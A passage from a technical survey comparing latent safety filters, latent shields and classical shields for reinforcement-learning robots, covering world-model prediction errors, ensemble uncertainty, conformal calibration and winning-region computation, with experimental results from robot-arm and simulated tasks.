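The reduction from 36% to 20% is only about 1.8 standard errors, so it could be due to chance. The difference in unfinished trials is much clearer. SQRL came close to the latent filter's violation rate only with a threshold so strict that the arm usually failed to lift the block.

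The third task used a real Franka arm and an open bag of Skittles. The world model was DINO-WM, a transformer that predicts features of future camera images. It learned from 1,300 trajectories: 1,000 of random actions, 150 in which the arm lifted the bag safely and 150 in which it spilled sweets. Labelling the first frame of each spill took about two and a half hours.

Nakamura and colleagues used the same filter with a human operator and with two policies that imitate demonstrations. It stopped the operator from jerking the bag up by its closed end, but did not interfere when the operator held the bag by the open end. One policy had learned from demonstrations with a sealed bag, and without the filter it spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter it spilled in 4, losing a single Skittle in three of those. The other policy was already careful, and spilled one Skittle in total both with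 and without the filter.

The filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a different table covering. It failed to prevent spills from M&M's bags, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the image encoder represented the M&M's bags as similar to the Skittles bags but that the transition model had never learned how M&M's bags move.

### AnySafe: a constraint given as an image

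The Skittles filter enforces one rule, and a new rule would require a new classifier and value function. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, train a single filter that takes the rule as an input. The user supplies an image of the unwanted outcome, such as sweets in a certain part of a table, and the margin measures how different the current state is from that image:

$$\ell(z; z_c) = -\cos\big(P(z), P(z_c)\big)$$

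Here $z_c$ is the encoded constraint image, cos is cosine similarity, and $P$ is a small network that keeps the features relevant to failure. During training, any recorded image can serve as the constraint, so the critic and actor learn to avoid many outcomes.

A state counts as a failure if its margin is at most a threshold $\delta$. Agrawal and colleagues set $\delta$ with conformal prediction, a statistical method that makes few assumptions about the data. They collect pairs of images that the user regards as the same failure and compute the margin for each pair. With 999 pairs and a permitted miss rate of 0.5%, $\delta$ is the 995th smallest margin. The margin of a new pair of the same kind is then at most $\delta$ with a probability of at least 99.5%. Subtracting $\delta$ from the margin everywhere lowers the exact value by the same amount, so the user can change the threshold without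 retraining.

This guarantee covers the similarity measure, not the learned value function. In a simulated car task, Agrawal and colleagues calibrated the filter to keep the car at least 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5 metres from a chosen point. The car still entered the forbidden area in 8% to 12% of runs, although its average closest distances were 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 metres.

In the same task, the safety policy kept the car safe in 92.4% of runs across many constraints, compared with 90.8% for a filter trained on one fixed constraint. The filter rated 8% of unsafe states as safe with the projection network $P$ and 48% without it. On a real robot arm that swept chocolates across a table, Agrawal and colleagues gave AnySafe a forbidden region between two regions for which they had trained separate fixed filters. AnySafe detected the danger, but none of the fixed filters did.

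Training $P$ required more detailed labels than safe or unsafe. For the sweeping task, Agrawal and colleagues labelled the objects' positions in 300 trajectories. They tested only constraints similar to images in the world model's training data. Later, *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) extended latent filters to constraints given in words, and *CrossSafe* (2026) works towards latent filters that transfer between different robot bodies.

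### Latent control barrier functions

The runtime rule replaces the whole action at the last moment, even if a small correction would be enough. In the Skittles task, it can prevent a spill by refusing to lift the bag at all. A control barrier function allows gentler corrections by limiting how fast the safety value may fall. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, choose the action closest to the task policy's that satisfies

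$$Q(z,a) - \epsilon \ \ge\ \alpha\big(Q(z,\pi_{\text{safe}}(z)) - \epsilon\big)$$

If $\epsilon = 0$, $\alpha = 0.9$ and the safest action has a value of 0.5, every action with a value of at least 0.45 is acceptable. The filter samples thousands of candidates and picks the acceptable one closest to the proposed action.

Screening actions with $Q$ works only if $Q$ differs between safer and riskier actions well before danger arises. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues found that the existing training procedure often fails to produce such differences. One reason is that the margin classifier jumps from strongly positive to strongly negative at the edge of the failure set. The value function learns the same jump, so nearly all actions look equally safe until it is too late for a small correction.

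They support this explanation with a theorem about Lipschitz constants, which measure how steeply a function can change:

$$L_V \le L_\ell\cdot\max\Big\{1,\ \frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma L_f}\Big\}\qquad\text{if } \gamma L_f < 1$$

$L_V$, $L_\ell$ and $L_f$ are the constants of the value, the margin and the dynamics. Because this is an upper bound, it shows that a smooth margin is sufficient for a smooth value. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues conclude that smooth values require smooth margins, which the bound does not show. The condition is also strict, since with their discount factor of 0.995, one step may increase the distance between nearby states by at most about 0.5%. They acknowledge that latent dynamics may not satisfy such assumptions.

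The remedy adds a penalty to the classifier's training that keeps the classifier's gradient close to a small target value between safe and failed examples. The penalty uses the same binary labels. In a simulated car task, it cut the largest one-step change in the margin from 1.2 to 0.17 without reducing accuracy.

The second reason is that the critic trains on the safety policy's actions, but the filter has to evaluate the task policy's actions. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues therefore let the task policy generate half of the imagined rollouts. As described, the critic's target on those rollouts also uses the task policy's next action. Taken literally, that target estimates what happens if the task policy continues, which is closer to what a latent shield checks.

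In the car task, the filters kept the car safe in 97% to 100% of runs, compared with 41% without a filter. The new filter's average correction was 45% smaller than that of a switching filter with the same smooth margin. Compared with a switching filter that used the original classifier, it was 27% smaller. The results on the real arm were clearer, with 60 runs per method:

| Method | Spilled | Stalled | Lifted safely |
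|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 62% | 0% | 38% |
| Switching filter | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier function, original margin | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Barrier function, smooth margin | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The switching filter turned every spill into a stalled attempt, while the barrier function with a smooth margin often guided the arm to a safe grasp. With the barrier function, the arm still stalled in 60% of runs from one of the three starting positions, because the corrections sometimes led to situations the task policy had not learned to handle. Sixty runs without a spill are compatible with a true spill rate of up to about 5%.

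### Comparison with latent shielding

None of these robot papers uses a latent shield as a baseline, so the two approaches can only be compared by design:

| | Latent shield (AMBS) | Latent safety filter |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | Chance that the task policy causes a violation within the look-ahead horizon | Smallest future margin under the safest policy |
| Data | The agent's own experience during training | Recorded trajectories that include failures |
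| World-model steps per decision | 7,680 | 1, or none if the critic scores actions directly |
| Random outcomes | Share of 512 sampled futures | Average over next states in training, one prediction at runtime |

A latent shield must run the task policy inside the world model. It can't do this with a human operator, and doing it with a policy that needs real camera images is awkward. A safety filter needs only the proposed action, which is why one filter could check an operator and two different policies.

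However, the safety filter needs accurate predictions for a wider range of actions than a shield does. A shield simulates what the task policy is likely to do, and the agent's own experience covers those actions well. The filter's value equation is based on the best possible escape, which may involve manoeuvres that hardly appear in the data. If the model wrongly predicts that such a manoeuvre works, the filter will let the agent depend on it.

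Recording data in advance lets researchers stage failures under controlled conditions, as with the 150 deliberate spills. A latent shield instead learns from violations the agent commits during training. But the robot experiments tested filters only on task policies that were already trained, so they don't show whether a filter could protect an agent that is still learning.

The filter's lower computing requirements matter most with large world models. On a graphics card with 48 GB of memory, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues needed 41 milliseconds to evaluate ten actions by predicting the next state with DINO-WM, and the card ran out of memory at 50 actions. It could not have simulated 512 parallel rollouts. Scoring 7,600 actions directly with the critic took about 10 milliseconds. With a smaller Dreamer model, Cao and Bansal measured 18 milliseconds per decision for the original filter.

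Latent shields handle randomness better than learned safety values do. For a random world model, Nakamura and colleagues replace $V(z')$ in the value equation with its average over possible next states. If even the safest action leaves a 25% chance of unavoidable failure (value −1) and otherwise leads to complete safety (value 1), the average is 0.5, which passes the 0.4 threshold they used in the block task. With its published settings, AMBS rejects an action if more than about 1% of its rollouts are unsafe.

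The runtime check has a similar weakness, because it samples only one next state. If the proposed action has a 10% chance of making failure unavoidable, the check misses the danger 90% of the time. Nakamura and colleagues mention that the value equation could use the worst of several samples instead of the average, but did not test this. Their real robot used a deterministic world model, which predicts a single future even when several are possible.

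## When the world model is wrong

Latent shields and latent safety filters both judge an action by a predicted future. The probability bound for sampled rollouts covers a shield only if the model's error at every step is tiny, which is hard to check for a trained network. Four different errors can lead to a wrong decision, and a remedy for one may do nothing for another. A car driving towards a wall illustrates all four:

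| Error | How it lets a violation through | How it blocks a safe action |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction errors grow along the rollout | The imagined car stops just short of the wall, but the real one hits it | The imagined car drifts into the wall, but the real one would stop in time |
| The data contain no similar state or action | The model predicts an ordinary stop for a speed it has never seen | The model predicts that an unfamiliar swerve will fail, although it would work |
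| The latent state lacks a relevant detail | Icy and dry roads have the same latent state, and the shield treats both as dry | The shield treats both as icy |
| The violation predictor mislabels a state | The rollout contains the crash, but the predictor rates it safe | The predictor mistakes a shadow for a crash |

Errors in the middle column cause accidents, while those in the right column reduce the agent's reward. The latter can persist, as with the corridor wrongly labelled unsafe, because the shield stops the agent from getting the experience that would correct them.

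### Errors that grow along a rollout

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, simulated a vehicle that heats up on a hot plate and must leave before it overheats. They trained a world model on colour and infrared images. A classifier missed about 0.7% of the unsafe cases when applied to latent states that included the latest observation, and about 4.3% when applied to 16-step rollouts, which had no new observations. False alarms rose less, from 3.6% to 4.8% of the safe cases.

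A second model, trained on colour images alone, missed about 4.5% of the unsafe cases with or without the 16 imagined steps. The images did not show the vehicle's temperature, and this mattered more than the length of the rollout.

Each real observation corrects the latent state, so the most distant predictions are the least reliable. The shield needs those predictions to act early.

### A safe outcome for an unseen action

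A rollout can also go wrong at its first step. Suppose a robot stands on square 2 of a corridor, and a stairwell begins at square 5. The robot can stay, step forward one square, or dash forward three, but the training data contain no dashes. The network still has to output something for a dash, and suppose it predicts the same movement as for a step. If the task policy proposes a dash and then stays put, the two futures are:

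$$\text{imagined: } 2 \to 3 \to 3 \to 3 \qquad\qquad \text{real: } 2 \to 5$$

With AMBS, all 512 rollouts would contain the same mistake. The share of rollouts judged safe would be 100%, above the required 99%, so the shield would allow the action and the robot would fall down the stairs.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a world model whose training data never showed a simulated car entering a certain rectangular hazard. When an imagined rollout drove the car into the hazard, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe position elsewhere. The combination of state and action that led to this prediction was unusual, but the predicted state looked ordinary, so a check for unusual latent states would miss the error.

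### Disagreement in an ensemble

Seo and colleagues detect such combinations with an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights. In their filter, UNISafe, five or ten small networks predict the next latent state from the current one and the action. The networks make similar predictions where the data are plentiful, but their predictions can differ for an action like the dash because the data don't constrain them there.

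Each network predicts a normal distribution, so the filter can separate missing knowledge from ordinary randomness. It uses the Jensen–Rényi divergence, which compares the entropy (the spread) of the combined predictions with the average entropy of the individual ones. For two networks that predict a single number with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the formula reduces to

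$$u = -\ln\frac{1+e^{-(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2/(4\sigma^2)}}{2}$$

If one network predicts that a dash covers one square and the other predicts three, both with $\sigma = 0.5$, then $u \approx 0.67$, close to the maximum of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If both networks predict very erratic movement, with $\sigma = 3$, the same means give only $u \approx 0.05$.

UNISafe treats a transition with $u$ above a threshold $\epsilon$ as a failure. It replaces the margin $\ell(z)$ in the safety value equation with $\min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon-u)\}$, where $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The safety policy therefore learns to avoid both known failures and situations that the model cannot predict. If even the safety policy's action causes too much disagreement, the robot halts and waits for a person.

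The threshold comes from conformal calibration, the same ranking method that sets AnySafe's threshold. For the simulated car, Seo and colleagues set aside 500 trajectories and scored each one by the level of disagreement that only 5% of its steps exceed. They used the 476th smallest score as the threshold. If a new trajectory comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 501 places in the combined ranking, so the probability that it is at or below the threshold is at least 476/501, or 95%, whatever the distribution of the scores.

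This limits false alarms on familiar data. It does not limit how many unfamiliar transitions the filter misses, because the calibration data contain none.

In one test, none of the 1,000 training trajectories entered the failure region, but the filter still identified 95% of the unsafe states and accepted 93% of the safe ones. Raising the threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states it identified to 43%, while lowering the threshold by 0.3 reduced the share of safe states it accepted to 85%.

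In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Seo and colleagues tested each method from 1,000 starting positions:

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter without an ensemble | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
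| UNISafe, ignoring ordinary randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The last version measures only how far apart the networks' mean predictions are. It had slightly fewer failures than the standard version, but it blocked so many actions that the arm often did not finish.

A filter that relies on a wrong model can be worse than no filter. With a task policy that imitated demonstrations, the filter without an ensemble raised the failure rate from 44% to 51%. UNISafe lowered it to 15%, although 28% of the attempts then ran out of time. On a real robot, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled a Jenga tower. The tower fell in 8% of the runs with UNISafe and in 82% with the filter without an ensemble.

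### Comparing predictions with observations

The networks in an ensemble can also agree on a wrong prediction. Cao and Bansal trained a world model of a car on a normal surface, then added a slippery zone where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The positions and actions were all familiar from the training data, so the ensemble's disagreement stayed low and the car hit an obstacle. Disagreement can show where data are scarce, but not that the environment has changed since the data were collected.

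Their own filter measures the error directly. At each step it compares the latent state that the model predicted, $\hat z_t$, with the one that the encoder infers from the new observation, $z_t$:

$$e_t = \lVert z_t - \hat z_t\rVert_2$$

In the slippery zone, this error rose sharply as soon as the car entered. The filter uses recent errors to set a radius around the next predicted state, then bases its decision on the lowest safety value it finds within that radius. Larger errors therefore make it more cautious. For example, if the predicted state has a safety value of 0.3 but a state within the radius has −0.1, the filter rejects the action.

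The radius is a quantile of past errors, and the filter adjusts the quantile's level $1-\alpha_t$ after every step:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha-\text{err}_t)$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the radius (a miss) and 0 otherwise. With the published values, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, which tends to widen the radius, and a step without a miss raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.01. These changes cancel out when one step in five is a miss. This method, adaptive conformal inference, controls the average miss rate even if conditions change.

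The filter also caps the radius, because a search too far from the prediction would reach latent states that correspond to nothing real. The cap comes from ordinary conformal calibration and weakens the guarantee. With the settings for a simulated robot arm, Cao and Bansal's theorem states that, with a probability of at least 95%, the share of steps with errors outside the radius is at most

$$0.2 + 0.1 + \frac{17}{T}$$

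for an episode of $T$ steps. For $T = 100$ this is 47%, so nearly half of the errors may lie outside the radius. The guarantee also concerns distances between latent states, not accidents.

The experiments are more encouraging. In the simulated vase task, the new filter had the fewest failures when the model had only its natural errors. Cao and Bansal then changed the model's time step or delayed the camera images. UNISafe then had the fewest failures but often stalled, while the new filter completed the task most often. They also tested a real arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, with the images delayed by ten steps, or two thirds of a second. The new filter prevented twice as many failures as the best alternative. It took 40 milliseconds per decision, about twice as long as the alternatives.

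The method can respond only after an observation has revealed an error, which may be too late if the accident is the first sign of that error. It can also overreact to chance, as when the tomato's bouncing caused a spike in the error although nothing had gone wrong. And if the predicted and inferred states both omit the same detail, they can match perfectly while the danger grows.

### Latent states that lack the relevant detail

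Kim and colleagues studied this problem with a real robot arm that held a pan of wax on a hotplate. The arm had to lift the pan before the wax exceeded 72 °C. A colour camera can show that the wax has melted, but not how hot it is. With a filter trained on colour images, the arm left the pan on the hotplate in 17 of 20 trials. With an additional infrared camera, it lifted the pan every time.

False alarms, like missed violations, can cause accidents, because they can keep the safety policy from learning the action that would prevent one. In 16-step rollouts, 14.9% of the colour-only model's predictions were false alarms and only 1.8% were missed violations. The false alarms included rollouts in which the arm lifted the pan. If lifting the pan appears to cause overheating, training gives the safety policy no incentive to do it. On average, the filter took over before the wax overheated, but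 the safety policy then usually left the pan where it was.

In the simulation with the hot plate, overheating became visible in colour images only after the vehicle had left the plate. The safety policy learned to stop the vehicle on the plate, where it overheated without the images showing it.

To detect such gaps before deployment, Kim and colleagues estimate the mutual information between an observation $X$ and the safety label $Y$:

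$$I(Y;X) = H(Y)-H(Y\mid X)$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains after the observation. A simple classifier on the encoder's output provides an estimate of the second term. The resulting score is a lower bound, so a low score may also mean that the classifier was too simple to extract the information.

For the wax, colour images removed 22% of the uncertainty and infrared images removed 80%. The difference in accuracy was much smaller, with 87% for colour and 97% for infrared, because most states were safe.

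The test can miss a different gap, where observations reveal a failure only after it happens. In another task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. Colour images removed 96% of the uncertainty about whether a spill had happened, but before a spill they did not show whether the bottle was full. Kim and colleagues found this gap by checking predictions of future spills. The colour-only model predicted less than a 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the action sequences that caused one. With a touch sensor on the gripper, the model made this mistake only once in 50 trials.

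The extra sensor can help even if it is available only during training. Kim and colleagues trained a third wax model that received colour images but had to reconstruct the infrared images as well. The arm then lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but it did so earlier and at much more variable temperatures than with an infrared camera. The model had apparently learned that lifting cools the wax, but it still could not infer how hot the wax was.

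### Where to put the safety labels

The encoder can discard details that are visible in the image, leaving them out of the latent state. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, measure how many safe actions a filter must refuse as a result. They divide recorded transitions into cells of similar latent states and actions. The overlap is the share of safe transitions that lie in a cell with at least one unsafe transition.

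Suppose one cell contains 60 safe transitions and one hazard, and another contains 40 safe transitions and no hazards. The overlap is 60%. A filter that makes one decision per cell can refuse the hazard only by refusing the 60 safe transitions too. Adding up all such cells proves that a filter of this kind that refuses every recorded hazard must also refuse a share of safe transitions at least as large as the overlap.

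Mootz and colleagues compared three designs in a simulated maze. A planner steered a ball to a goal, and a filter checked each action and braked if necessary. In each episode a block stood in a random place, visible only in the camera image. The labels trained either a classifier on top of a finished world model, the world model itself together with its other tasks, or a separate encoder used only by the filter. All three filters had a threshold calibrated to accept at most 2% of hazards:

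| Where the labels enter | Overlap | Hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on a finished model | 96–97% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30% | 39% |
| World model's training loss | 94–96% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% | 32% |
| Separate encoder | 44–46% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 48% of all episodes ended in a collision. The separate encoder reduced collisions to 7%. The other two designs reduced them further, to 4% and 1%, but they often stopped the ball before it had gone far.

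Mootz and colleagues also rendered 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same action was hazardous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter on the finished model made the same decision for both scenes in every pair. The filter with the separate encoder classified both scenes correctly in 86% of the pairs.

The result for the training loss matters for latent shields because their violation loss also trains the world model's encoder. The training loss helped very little in the maze, but that world model was not trained to reconstruct images, so it was probably less likely than a Dreamer model to retain information about the block. Mootz and colleagues trained only one model of each of the first two kinds, in one environment.

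The overlap is better for ranking latent states than for predicting refusals. The overlap depends on cell size, and the trained classifiers refused far fewer safe actions than we would predict from it because they can make different decisions within a cell.

### Violation predictors that mislabel states

The violation predictor can misclassify a latent state even if the rollout is correct and the latent state contains every relevant detail. A better predictor can fix that error, but no predictor can distinguish a safe state from an unsafe one if both have exactly the same latent state.

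The obvious remedy is to train on more failures. Seo and colleagues started with 1,000 expert trajectories that avoided an obstacle and added different numbers of random ones, some of which hit it. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on safe and on unsafe states:

| Random trajectories added | Without an ensemble | With an ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 84% |
| 50 | 84% | 93% |
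| 500 | 97% | 97% |

With no examples of failure, the filter without an ensemble did no better than guessing. Adding the ensemble made up for much of this because the failures also occurred in unfamiliar states. It would not correct a predictor's errors in familiar states. These classifiers also used the car's true position and heading, which made the task easier than learning from images.

Another remedy is to calibrate the shield's threshold on known failures. Kim and colleagues did this for the rice bottle, where the predicted spill probabilities were too low because the model could not observe the rice, but the method works whatever the cause of the error. They recorded 50 spills, noted the spill probability that the model had predicted for each, and set the threshold at the sixth smallest. The shield accepts an action sequence only if its predicted spill probability is below the threshold.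 By the same ranking argument as before, a new sequence that would cause a spill has at most a 6/51 chance, or about 12%, of being accepted.

The resulting threshold was 2% for the colour-only model and 24% for the model with the touch sensor. When the bottle was full, both shields let the arm spill rice in 7 of 50 trials, close to the intended rate. When it was empty, the colour-only shield allowed 18% of the harmless pours, compared with 60% for the touch-sensor shield. Calibration prevented most of the spills that the colour-only shield had missed, but it also made the shield refuse most safe pours, because the model still lacked the information that the touch sensor provided.

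### What conformal calibration guarantees

The guarantee holds on average across the kinds of cases in the calibration data, so the error rate can be much higher for some kinds. In the maze, the filter on the finished world model accepted about 2% of all hazards but 15% of those caused by the block.

The intended 12% miss rate is also an average over possible calibration sets. With only 50 spills, the threshold depends heavily on which spills are in the set. If the scores vary continuously, there is about a 5% chance that the shield's true miss rate is above 20%.

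The ranking argument requires the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that reordering them all would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from the same distribution meet this condition. With conformal calibration, the world model can be inaccurate, but the calibration data must resemble what the agent will encounter.

A shield can break this condition when it overrides an action, because the agent then reaches states it would not otherwise have reached. Cao and Bansal note that the calibration set may contain no such recovery actions. The rice experiment largely avoided the problem because the calibration spills came from the same task policy and each trial ended at the first override. In the maze, Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random actions, whereas the planner chooses its actions to reach a goal. If the planner's route exposed it only to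 hazards caused by the block, the filter on the finished model could accept about 15% of them, even though it was calibrated to 2%.

The problem is worse for an agent that is still learning, because its policy changes with every update. If it learns to avoid the hazards the shield recognises, the shield will miss a growing share of the remaining hazards. Recalibrating the threshold would require new violations by the current policy, which the shield is there to prevent. Adaptive conformal inference does not need violations, because every step supplies a new prediction error whether or not anything dangerous happens. But because it relies on prediction errors, it can control only those errors and not the rate of violations.

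## Comparison with shields computed from finite abstractions

Calibration limits only average error rates. A classical shield can prevent all violations during and after training, but only if it is given a correct finite model of the environment.

### Deleting states until nothing changes

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* computes a shield from a finite abstraction of the environment and a finite automaton for the safety rule, like the one in RECREG. The abstraction has finitely many states and lists every state that could follow each state and action, without probabilities. The algorithm combines the abstraction and the automaton into one model, where each state pairs a situation in the environment with a state of the automaton.

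The paper's example is a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while a valve is open. The tank must never fill up or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The abstraction tracks the water level, and the automaton counts how long the valve has been in its current position. Opening the valve at 94 litres commits the controller to three seconds of inflow, which could add 6 litres and fill the tank. The shield therefore forbids opening it above 93 litres. The combined model has only 602 states, partly because it leaves out the heater. The heater's energy use is unknown, and the agent learns to minimise it by trial and error.

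To find out which actions to forbid, the algorithm treats the combined model as a game. The agent chooses an action, and an opponent then chooses the worst of the possible next states. Let $\mathrm{Post}(s,a)$ be the set of states that the model allows after action $a$ in state $s$. The algorithm starts with all states that do not break the rule and repeatedly deletes those without a safe action:

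$$W_0=\{\text{safe states}\},\qquad W_{k+1}=\{s\in W_k : \mathrm{Post}(s,a)\subseteq W_k \text{ for some action } a\}$$

The computation stops when a round deletes nothing. The remaining set $W$ is the winning region, the states from which some choice of actions avoids violations forever. Koenighofer and colleagues note that the computation takes time proportional to the size of the model.

On the conveyor belt with five squares that ends in a vat of acid, the deletion runs backwards from the acid:

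| Round | Deleted state | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Acid | It breaks the rule |
| 1 | Square 5 | Every action leads into the acid |
| 2 | Square 4 | Every action leads to square 5 |
| 3 | Square 3 | Every action leads to square 4 |
| 4 | Square 2 | Every action leads to square 3 |
| 5 | Square 1 | Every action leads to square 2 |
| 6 | None | A robot beside the belt can stay there |

Stepping onto the belt leads to square 1, which is no longer in $W$, so the shield forbids it. With a belt of 100 squares, the algorithm needs 100 rounds instead of five and reaches the same result. The algorithm runs once, before the robot moves, whereas a shield that relied on rollouts alone would have to simulate 101 steps every time the robot stood beside the belt.

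The algorithm deletes the same squares even if the belt usually stands still and moves only now and then. As long as the model includes movement as a possible outcome, the opponent can choose it every time.

### Why a shielded agent never leaves the winning region

At each step, the shield checks whether all possible results of the proposed action lie in $W$. It executes the action if they do, and otherwise substitutes one that passes the check. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* suggests that the agent rank its actions so that the shield can execute the highest-ranked safe one.

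Let $s_t$ be the state of the combined model that corresponds to the real situation at step $t$. If $s_0$ is in $W$, then $s_t$ is in $W$ at every later step. The proof is by induction:

1. **Start.** $s_0$ is in $W$ by assumption.
2. **A safe action exists.** Suppose $s_t$ is in $W$. The algorithm stopped without deleting $s_t$, so at least one action $a$ satisfies $\mathrm{Post}(s_t,a)\subseteq W$. The shield therefore always has an action to execute.
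3. **The next state is in $W$.** The real environment moves to a state that the model allows after this action, so $s_{t+1}\in\mathrm{Post}(s_t,a)\subseteq W$.

Since $W$ contains no state that breaks the rule, the agent never commits a violation. This does not depend on the agent's policy, so it holds for an untrained network that acts at random as well as for a trained one. The guarantee holds over any horizon, with no failure probability that could accumulate. It also covers the replacement actions, whereas AMBS executes its backup policy's action without checking it.

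The shield blocks an action only if, in some environment consistent with the abstraction, taking it could lead to an unavoidable violation. This is because the algorithm deletes a state in round $k$ only if the opponent can force a violation from there within $k$ steps.

A fixed shield also preserves convergence. Koenighofer and colleagues explain that the environment and the shield together form another decision process of the same kind, so a learning algorithm that converges without the shield also converges with it. This argument does not apply to a latent shield, because it changes whenever its world model trains.

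### Every real transition must be in the abstraction

Step 3 of the proof depends on the model being right. Let $\phi$ map each real situation to its state in the model. The abstraction is sound if, whenever action $a$ can take the real environment from $x$ to $x'$,

$$\phi(x')\in\mathrm{Post}(\phi(x),a)$$

In addition, $\phi$ must not map a real violation to a state that the model treats as safe.

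In one respect, this condition is easier to satisfy than the accuracy condition for latent shields, which limits the error in every predicted probability. An engineer writing a classical abstraction does not need to know how often the wind blows a drone sideways, only that it can. The model may also include transitions that never occur in reality, which make the shield stricter but do not invalidate the proof. If there are too many, the winning region may be empty, and then no shield exists for that model and rule.

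A missing transition is more serious. Suppose the engineer forgets that the belt moves and models its five squares as ordinary floor. In this model, a robot can stand still on any square, so the algorithm deletes only the acid, and $W$ contains the whole belt. Each step of the proof holds within the model. The shield therefore lets the robot step onto the belt. On square 5, it blocks the robot from walking into the acid but allows it to stand still, and the belt then carries the robot into the acid.

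The error becomes visible well before that, when the robot stands still on square 1 and ends up on square 2, four steps from the acid. But *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* counts any contradiction of the abstraction as a win for the agent, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. After a contradiction, the shield permits every action. A designer could use the contradiction to trigger an emergency stop instead, much as Cao and Bansal's filter becomes more cautious after a prediction error. That would not help on this belt, because no action can get the robot off, but it could help a drone that encounters an unexpected gust.

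The shield also has to determine the current state correctly. Koenighofer and colleagues note that a shield can keep an agent out of a state marked "collision", but it cannot ensure that a vision system recognises the obstacle. Researchers have computed more restrictive shields for agents that see only part of the state, but the underlying planning problems are hard or even undecidable. Latent shields work directly from images.

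### Shields that tolerate some risk

A worst-case model treats a gust of wind that occurs every day and one that occurs once a century alike. If every route carries some risk, however small, the winning region is empty. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore add probabilities to the finite model. They use a model checker, a program that computes exactly how likely a finite model is to satisfy a given property. For each action, it calculates the lowest probability of a violation that the agent can still achieve after taking it. Call this the action's risk. The shield permits $a$ if

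$$\delta\cdot\mathrm{risk}(a)\le\min_{a'}\mathrm{risk}(a')$$

This $\delta$ sets how strict the shield is and is unrelated to the failure probability in the sampling bound. With $\delta=1$, the shield permits only the safest actions, and with $\delta=0$ it permits everything. With $\delta=0.5$, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one, so the limit is 4% if the safest action has a 2% risk and 80% if it has a 40% risk. If the safest action has no risk, the shield blocks even an action with a one-in-a-million risk.

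Jansen and colleagues tested this on Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze and avoids ghosts. They knew the maze but had to learn the ghosts' behaviour, so they watched the ghosts in small mazes and counted how often each one turned in a given direction when the player was, for example, near and to the north. This shield is therefore partly learned, and its probabilities can be wrong, but a person still specified which states and moves exist.

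One of Jansen and colleagues' mazes gives a model with about $10^{50}$ states if it records which dots the player has collected. The dots do not affect whether a ghost catches the player, and without them about $10^{12}$ states remain. They reduced the problem further by looking only ten steps ahead and treating each ghost separately, which left many models of about a million states each. For the largest maze, the model checker still needed about five and a half hours on one processor core.

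During 300 training games in the smallest maze, with one ghost, the agent's win rate rose from 4% without the shield to 84% with it. With three ghosts, it rose from 1% to 7%. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the agent never won, although its average score rose from −129 to 340. Jansen and colleagues explain that looking ten steps ahead is not enough to avoid being surrounded for long. The conveyor-belt problem therefore also occurs in a model that the checker can analyse exactly. Jansen and colleagues kept the horizon short because the probability of an eventual violation is often 1, and because errors in the learned ghost behaviour accumulate.

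Like AMBS, this shield limits the risk of each decision but not the total risk. Heck and colleagues give an example with three stages. At each of the first two, the agent can choose between a safe option and one with an extra 10% risk. The last stage has an unavoidable 10% risk. Taking the risky option once and then playing safe has a risk of $0.1+0.9\times0.1=19\%$, which is less than twice the minimum of 10%, so a shield with $\delta=0.5$ permits it at the first stage. The shield permits the risky option at the second stage by the same calculation, and an agent that takes it both times has a total risk of $1-0.9^3\approx27\%$.

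Koenighofer and colleagues' shield instead permits an action if the agent can still keep the risk over the next $h$ steps below a fixed threshold. They acknowledge that this can also let risk accumulate. In their demonstration, a drone delivers a package in a grid where the wind pushes it off course 5% of the time, and the shield looks 20 steps ahead. With a threshold of 3% or 5%, the agent learned faster and earned more reward than with no shield or with a threshold of zero, which forced the drone to fly all the way around a building.

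### Keeping the total risk within a limit

The method in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, in which the agent carries a "safety level" from state to state, does limit the total risk of a run. Its starting point is the smallest probability $\beta(s)$ of ever reaching an unsafe state from $s$. This is 1 for unsafe states, and for all others it satisfies

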